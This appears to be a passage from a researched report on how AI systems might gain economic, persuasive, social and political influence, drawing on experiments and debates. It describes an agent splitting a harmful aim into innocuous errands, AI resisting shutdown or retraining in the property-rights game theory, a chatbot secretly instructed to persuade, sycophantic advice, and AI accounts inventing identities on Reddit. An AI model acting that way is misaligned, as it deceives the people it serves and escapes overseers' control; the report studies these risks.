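The median price per worker on RentAHuman in February was $25. If a one-off job at that price costs the worker $10 to do properly and faking it carries no penalty, the employer has to catch more than 40% of fakes to deter faking. If the worker expects another $475 of work from the same employer, catching 2% is enough.

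A human employer can raise F by going to court, but an AI acting alone has to pay workers more, check their work more or offer them steady work. Steady work is usually the cheapest of these options, and most firms rely on it, but it requires a legal employer, so the AI would need a company or a cooperative human to serve as one.

Checking also burdens workers. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the task listings asked for photos and 31% for proof of identity. Listings labelled as coming from agents or bots asked for photos more often than those labelled human (57% against 35%). Agents might have more trouble trusting people, but these listings also involved more physical tasks, where a photo is the obvious proof. They also came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare leaves the differences for a new study to test.

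Other services are hard to check, even if the AI pays more. An AI that hires a lobbyist can confirm that she met the minister, but not how hard she argued or whether a rival is also paying her. Few people will risk prison for $25, and a guard who works only for wages may leave when the wages stop. Workers can also refuse a request, as Luna's clerk sometimes does.

A dishonest employer could get around some refusals by hiding the purpose of the work. JURIST warns that an agent could split one harmful aim into many small errands and give each to a different worker, so none would know what the errands were for. Human criminals have long done this, but an agent could write hundreds of requests in minutes.

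However, splitting the work makes it less reliable, because one failed errand can ruin the whole plan, and workers who don't know the plan's purpose can't use their judgment to fix problems. For example, a courier who doesn't know that a parcel is for a wedding may go home when the road closes instead of finding another way.

The workers may not see the whole plan, but the company that handles the listings and payments could. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 February listings, which included some requests for fraud and impersonation. The rules flagged 52 listings, one of them wrongly. Such rules catch listings that look suspicious by themselves. To catch a series of errands that each look harmless, a platform would have to compare requests from the same account or payer, and identity checks can help it do that. The checks also shut out honest people. When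 the Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST article signed up, the site listed bounties as unavailable in Iran.

### The dispute over AI property rights

Salib and Goldstein want to remove many of the legal obstacles described above. They argue that future AI systems at least as capable as people should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because this would make people safer.

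They reason that a company will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ even partly from its own. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. These illustrative payoffs have that structure, with people's payoff first in each cell.

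| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, since it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable, and they would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

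Trade can benefit both sides. Suppose that peace allows deals worth 4 more to each, such as a new medicine in return for computing power. Mutual peace is now worth 7 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5, so neither side gains by attacking first. But in this simple version, each side should still attack if it expects the other to, because attacking would then be worth 1 and staying peaceful 0. Peace therefore also depends on each side trusting the other to keep it. The many small deals that Salib and Goldstein have in mind might help to build that trust.

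Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, arguing that people would benefit from a legal system that gives AI systems reasons to avoid violence and theft. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi adds that AI systems with property would have a reason to leave human property alone even if human labour became worthless, because seizing human property would make all property less secure, including their own. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he also says that developers would have a stronger commercial reason to align AI systems that could demand wages, presumably because an AI that shares its developer's aims would ask for less.

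History gives some reason to doubt Assadi's argument. Settlers in North America and Australia took land from the people who lived there while protecting one another's property. AI systems could similarly protect one another's property but not people's.

Critics also doubt that the payoffs would stay favourable. If AI systems became so capable that attacking carried little risk and won them nearly everything, the 5 in the table might become 20. The gains from trade might also shrink as people had less to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research and would need six minutes to do some bookkeeping that takes a person an hour. Those six minutes would cost the AI $100 in lost research earnings, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that. But if it can rent a second computer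 to do the same work for $1, nobody will pay a person more than $1 for that hour. Trade would still be possible, but the person couldn't live on the wage.

The most important objection for gradual influence is that AI systems allowed to own property might end up with most of it. When Salib and Goldstein discussed *AI Rights for Human Safety* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether AI systems would soon own everything. One of the two answered that it depends partly on whether people stay better, or relatively better, at producing some things. He cited what economists call cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufactured goods got cheaper and a larger share of spending went to services such as nursing, where productivity grew more slowly. In the same way, people could keep a large share of income if customers still wanted human nurses and teachers.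 They would lose that protection if customers came to like AI nurses and teachers just as much.

Barnett accepts that the human share may fall. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful disempowerment" in which people lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but keep their rights and do not become dramatically poorer. His critics may well agree with that forecast and still see it as a defeat. Anyone who expects AI systems to fight for resources if they can't own any might accept a smaller share to avoid that conflict. Someone who thinks developers can keep AI systems under control as property would see no benefit in giving up influence. Some critics want to withhold property rights at least until developers can show that an AI's aims are safe.

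Critics also worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already settle conflicts between people's rights, and could also settle conflicts between people's rights and an AI's. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* adds that people can pause an AI without permanently harming it, so a pause might not violate its rights. An AI with its own money could still hire lawyers to contest every pause, as companies do when a regulator tries to suspend their licences.

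## How well does AI change people's minds?

An AI that can't own money or sign a contract can still influence people by talking to them. Persuasion is harder to forbid than owning property, because an AI that gives useful advice will change some minds whatever its aims. How much influence it gains this way depends on how much a conversation changes people's views and how many people are willing to finish one.

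### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments have a similar design. People rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to chat with a persuader or to chat about something unrelated, and afterwards they rate the statement again. Because chance alone decided who met the persuader, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and any difference between them afterwards measures the persuader's effect:

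effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating after the unrelated chat

If the first group ends at 62 and the second at 52, the effect is 10 points.

The number of voters who switch sides after a ten-point shift depends on how many started near the middle of the scale, so it is not necessarily ten in a hundred. If 100 people all move from 30 to 40, none of them cross the middle, but all of them do if they move from 45 to 55. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Pushing everyone up by one point then carries about 2% of people past 50. If the curve is centred on 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the same push carries about 0.04% past 50.

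People can also change a rating without giving anything up, so some researchers measure real choices too, such as whether someone signs a petition or donates money.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against unusually strong human persuaders. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

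The first experiment covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by one point, too little to distinguish from chance. The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their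 careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, even the best individual human had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Some of these people would probably have changed their answer anyway, but the result illustrates how an average shift of 14 points can occur alongside a much larger share of opponents switching sides.

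In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. The canvassers had to type, which may not be how they persuade best. Also, someone who gives an extra 14p might still refuse to set up a monthly donation.

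In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

So the AI probably had no special insight into how people think. It gave people more information in the same conversation, making about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of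 a strong case, which would help a persuader with bad arguments just as much.

If AI's advantage comes from speed, it should lose much of that advantage in spoken conversation, because nobody can take in 294 words in a second. Human campaigners could also narrow the gap with prepared text, which the experiment ruled out by disabling copy and paste. But even the slowed-down AI tied with coached champion debaters, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once, far more than the few conversations a debater can hold at a time.

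### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared 17 models in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. It estimated that making a model ten times larger adds 1.59 points to its effect, and making it a hundred times larger adds 3.19. Two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart. They differed in their later training, which follows a model's initial training on a mass of text.

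The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. At that rate, a 10-point rise through computing power alone would take about 360,000 times as much. A sudden jump is more likely to come from training models specifically to persuade, for example by rewarding them when users say they are convinced.

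Personalisation has worried people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company claimed to sway voters with messages based on their personal data. The evidence that it makes AI more persuasive is mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, some studies found a gain of about 3 points and others found little or none. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor a dialogue did much better than one generic message. The larger UK study found dialogue 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages, but found little benefit from tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics. A chatbot that has talked to someone for years may know things about them that are far more useful for persuasion than their age and party.

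Persuasiveness also varies by developer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

The *International AI Safety Report* also collects effect sizes from a range of experiments. The experiments use different measures, so the numbers below are not a ranking.

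| What the AI did | People | AI's effect (points) | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued about policy in conversation | 76,977 | 12 | None |
| Argued about policy in a single text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrote political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Argued against conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 | None |
| Suggested biased wording to people writing about social media | 1,506 | 13 | None |
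| Tried to change answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Tried to cause errors in people's work | 108 | 40 (rise in error rate) | None |

In the two experiments with single texts, AI was about as persuasive as people. This fits the speed explanation, because human authors can take as long as they need to fill a page with facts.

In the 2025 study, the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate information, and training that increased persuasiveness reduced accuracy. The contest with debaters suggests that dishonesty carries little penalty in a short chat. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what the partner said was false. Accuracy varied a lot, though, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. An AI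 that advises the same person for years would also have more to lose if that person checked its claims.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

A different kind of conversation seems to work best when an AI is trying to get people to act rather than just agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

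The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, a version that focused on facts about the issue was one of the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst of eight at getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best version.

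This is probably because the two effects involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Sympathisers who haven't signed don't need more facts. An AI could therefore gain some political influence without changing anyone's mind, by finding people who already agree with it and getting them to act. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the experiments don't show that the same people would attend a meeting or change their vote.

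### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These conversations were all short and aimed at a single result, whereas the AI adviser in the town arguing about cars pushed a little every day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something close to the adviser's approach.

Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before any persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per session. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against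 their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The figure of 1 percentage point is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. In the open conversation, opinions shifted by about 12% of the scale's length and 21% of people switched sides, which again shows that scale points and votes are only loosely related.

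The hidden chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but four in ten users still never encountered it. The lack of openings can't fully explain the small effect, though. Among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated shift was 0.09 points on the five-point scale, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A remark about basic income within advice about a household budget may be too slight to change anyone's mind, however often the chatbot makes one.

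Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it measurably less during the experiment.

The comparison favours the open conversation in one way, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the time of the final survey. This matters because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from their opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would fall from 0.49 to about 0.07, hardly more than the hidden chatbot's effect. The hidden chatbot's effect would also fade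 if the chatbot stopped making arguments, but it could continue making them.

Whether continued pushing would gain anything depends on how quickly people drift back. In the town example, opinion returned towards its usual level by 1% of the gap each day, which limited how far a steady push could move it. A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months is about 0.6% a day if the rate is constant, which gives a limit of about 160 times the daily push. This is only a rough guide, because real opinions probably drift back quickly at first and slowly later. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the hidden effect was building up. That fits a low limit, although slow growth from such a small start would be hard to see in two months.

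A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Take an evenly balanced referendum where chance events typically move the result by 2 percentage points either way. If every voter uses a chatbot that adds 1 point to one side, that side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 69%. If only one voter in five uses it, the gain is 0.2 points and the chance is 54%. An AI might try to sway the vote for an increase that small, but only if the result mattered to its goals and nobody noticed what it was doing.

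Slanted advice could have a larger effect on people who ask about the subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly either favoured social media or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income, and 60% of that shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ, but a council that asks its AI adviser about traffic every week is much more like these users than someone who wants help with a budget. The main result is therefore more reassuring about hidden influence over the general public than over officials and managers who consult an AI about the decision it is steering.

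The experiment also does not rule out larger effects from a model trained or instructed to persuade more forcefully. The researchers deliberately gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. Users knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. On the other hand, few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive questions.

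They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. This works for a chatbot that anyone can use, but it would be much harder with an assistant that advises one ministry in private.

### Getting people to listen

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have no choice about hearing the argument. In the donation experiment, the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost them about £2 in wages and raised an extra 21p for charity.

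Campaigns have to find people who are willing to talk to a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a US campaign that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted 10,000 voters, 170 would reply and 17 to 34 would have long conversations. If everyone who replied changed sides at the same rate as people in the open conversation about basic income, about 36 would switch. If only the long conversations worked, between 4 and 7 would switch.

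The cost of reaching people also explains why AI has not made persuasion almost free. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would help a campaign, but it would not let a small group outspend a large one.

Waiting for voters to raise politics themselves doesn't help much either. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

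The experiments usually present only one side, whereas rivals in a real contest respond. Opposing campaigns can rent the same models, and voters have already heard a lot from both sides before a presidential election. This may be why AI changes views of candidates less than views of little-discussed policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment before a US presidential election in which a chatbot shifted support for the candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is still considerably more than a typical video advertisement achieves.

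Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, use these obstacles to argue against expecting AI to decide elections. People hold their political views firmly and distrust political messages, and every message competes for limited attention. They also note that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Simon now accepts that AI can be better than seasoned campaigners at raising money, but still thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He worries more that governments and the media will lose people's trust by using AI carelessly.

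Tadepalli finds the same absence of visible effects in 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect an election and an advertisement can't hold a conversation. Tadepalli also mentions OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of those operations gained much of an audience, but OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

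At least one field test had the opposite result. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users, partly because they invented backgrounds such as being a trauma counsellor. The forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first. The result supports Simon and Altay's view that getting attention is the hard part, but it also shows that AI can change people's minds when they want to listen.

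The sceptics have good evidence against the claim that AI can persuade a whole country of anything, but much less against an effect of one or two percentage points, which no one could detect from an ordinary election result.

### Could AI become superhuman at persuasion?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether this has begun depends on what counts as persuasion. In short text conversations, AI is already more persuasive than every group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But persuasion in the wider sense also includes winning someone's trust over months, negotiating a treaty or starting a movement.

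Linch Zhang, who uses this wider sense, places AI on a rough scale from the median person through the median professional to the best people alive. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not* (Linch, 2026) puts overall ability somewhere between the median person and the median professional. A December essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, estimates that AI is between professional and peak human level in the laboratory, but between median and professional level in the real world.

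Zhang gives the lower figure mainly because AI has had so little visible effect outside experiments. Industries that depend on persuasion also seem to use AI about as much as other office work does, and far less than software engineering. Sales departments would presumably use it more if it could sell as well as it writes code. But experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers can't ethically let it lie and manipulate as freely as the Reddit accounts did.

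Zhang uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best people in several important respects, such as a more gifted politician than Bill Clinton, but not able to hypnotise anyone. The December essay considers this reasonably likely in the near future, though Zhang has recently become less confident that it will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. Most of these abilities have no accepted test, so the forecast relies largely on judgment. The measured gains from larger models are also modest, and producing facts faster would not by itself make an AI a great diplomat.

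AI could still change many minds without becoming superhuman. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people are likely hard to sway in important ways during brief contact with strangers, but that friends and partners probably influence them much more. That kind of influence takes a lot of time with one person, which few persuaders have. A canvasser has a few minutes on the doorstep, while a chatbot that someone talks to every evening could have several hundred hours a year.

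## How could AI gain standing in social life and politics?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may grow fond of it, start to act on its advice and eventually leave some decisions to it. Any of these could give an AI more lasting influence than changing the person's opinion would, since opinion changes mostly fade within months. An AI could also gain influence in politics by helping people gain power.

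### How attached do people get?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in the user.

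After a month, people with the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their wish for future AI companionship was also about 6 points higher. The measure closest to influence is reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on what it said. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The subject of the conversations had a larger effect on reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics.

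People grew more attached to the AI even as they enjoyed the conversations less. They initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but that lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. About 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. A month of warm conversation did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

Researchers assigned the warm versions at random, so this is strong evidence that warmth causes attachment, though the average effects are small. Some other findings are weaker. People were twice as likely to spend time saying goodbye to the AI after a month as after one conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. The AI also never asked anyone for a favour, so the trials don't show what attached people would do for it.

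### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users attached to GPT-4o, a model known for its warm and flattering style, protested when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. So many people protested that OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and this time did not reverse the decision.

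Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from just 381 accounts during the first nine days of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and found 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

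These posts are good evidence of what campaigners wanted, but weak evidence of how common such attachment is. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. About a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so that could be several hundred thousand people, of whom perhaps 1–2% posted for the campaign.

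The campaign gained the model about six more months in ChatGPT. Supporters were still campaigning in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. One had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would be a much bigger concession than restoring GPT-4o to ChatGPT, because anyone with enough computing power could then run it, and OpenAI could never retire it.

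Users can protect a model even if it has no aim of surviving. GPT-4o may have had no such aim, and neither Lai nor Wu presents it as the organiser of the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) repeats a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If a developer had to withdraw a much more popular model because it was dangerous, similar protests could delay the withdrawal when delay would be most harmful.

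### AI personas that users spread

In 2025, some people also began to promote personas that had appeared in their chats. The essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, describes users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o. They posted its manifestos on Reddit, started communities for it, campaigned for AI rights and shared text meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez sees many of these personas as parasites, because they reinforce false beliefs and get users to help them spread.

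Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, but did not sample them systematically or count how many fitted the pattern. The essay is therefore decent evidence that such cases exist, but weak evidence about how common they are or what causes them. One reader suggested that users might simply think they were helping conscious beings in trouble, in which case the users would be making the choices, out of misguided altruism. Kirk's trial slightly supports this explanation, because a month with a warm AI raised people's belief that AI is truly conscious by about 5 points out of 100, although most still did not believe it.

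The essay *Persona Parasitology* considers what the comparison with parasites predicts. One test is whether a persona or message keeps spreading after its first promoters stop. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a post on a message board for AI agents that asked every agent to copy it into all its future posts. Seven bots posting at the same rate had written most of the copies, which made the post seem to be spreading, and activity soon died down after they stopped. Human users may spread personas and messages better than those agents did, but a few people who post constantly can create the same false impression on a human forum.

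### When a billion people ask the same adviser

People don't have to feel anything for an AI to take its advice, and one model can advise millions of them at once.

Suppose a million people are deciding how much to save for retirement. If each asks a different friend, and each friend's suggestion is typically 10% too high or too low at random, the errors nearly cancel, and the average error is typically about 10% ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.01%. If everyone asks the same AI model and it suggests 1% too much, the average error is 1%, a hundred times larger. Each person gets better advice than a friend would typically give, but the model changes their total savings far more than the friends do.

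The effect also depends on how much weight people give the advice. A simple model is

final choice = w × own first judgement + (1 − w) × advice

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about a municipal task, saw numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. When they had recommendations from two AI sources, they gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight, so if both sources leaned the same way by 1%, the final forecast would move by about 0.67%. The experiment was small, and people had little reason to hold strong views.

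People also say that they follow AI advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 participants in the UK. Among those who spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, 75% reported two weeks later that they had followed its advice. The rate was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have meant to do the same thing anyway. People also seem to be selective about which advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

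A test with real money gave a much less impressive result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a ChatGPT model, some discussed it with another person, and some got no advice. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out that the AI reduced donations by as much as £10.

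The model's advice did not reflect its own strong preference. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. It seems to have adapted to what each person already wanted, endorsing their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Flattery may therefore give people some accidental protection from a model's own preferences. But an AI deliberately steering towards an outcome might flatter people without changing its recommendation to suit them.

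Flattering advice can still change what people do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 standard tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each person first said which way they leaned. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that lean. Yet the advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the AI also gave them useful information. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart.

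Such a change can fail to show up in an average. If generous people cut their gifts from £60 to £50 and an equal number of less generous people raise theirs from £10 to £20, the average stays at £35. So Maier's nearly equal averages don't prove that the advice did nothing. The point people move towards is what matters for an AI trying to steer outcomes. If the information behind the advice were slanted, both groups could end up closer together and further from where they would otherwise have settled. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users allow for flattery they are used to. Users may find it much harder to allow for a slant they don't know about.

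There is less evidence about officials. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that UK public-sector professionals already used generative AI widely and had little guidance on it. The survey didn't measure how often officials changed a decision because of what a model wrote.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares a politician who consults a model to an employer who delegates work to someone who knows more about it. The politician can't easily check an analysis of a 200-page bill without doing the work the model was supposed to save. Ministers have the same problem with civil servants, but copies of one model used in thirty countries might all share the same bias, which is unlikely among those countries' civil servants.

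### Giving AI decisions to make

Voters have shown little interest in electing an AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists AI candidates and virtual politicians from New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, and concludes that they drew more media attention than votes. In 2022 the "AI Mayor" of Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, got 516 votes, and its support had fallen since an earlier election.

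A government can appoint an AI without asking voters. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so legal authority stayed with a person. Such titles may be a poor guide to influence, because a prime minister can ignore an AI minister and a clerk may follow every suggestion from software without a title.

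An AI's informal authority is harder to measure because it leaves few traces. Suppose an official decides 100 benefit claims with an AI's recommendation on each. On 90, the official would have reached the same decision alone. On the other ten, the official overrules the AI once and otherwise follows it. The AI has changed nine decisions, but the records show only that the official accepted 99 recommendations. They would look much the same if the official had stopped reading the claims. To measure the AI's influence, the office could have officials decide some randomly chosen claims before they see the recommendation.

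Companies already let AI make some decisions, as Andon Labs does with Luna's shop. People at the lab still reviewed the dismissal Luna recommended, which is practical for a single shop. A manager responsible for a thousand shops would probably approve most recommendations without reading them.

Voters could also delegate decisions to AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* discusses giving each citizen a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and might vote for them. This avoids putting one AI in charge of everyone. But if most agents ran on the same model and it misread people's preferences in the same direction, the result could resemble a bloc vote that no voter had chosen.

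In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and think people should do so in many cases. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping people in charge, though neither mentioned Anthropic by name.

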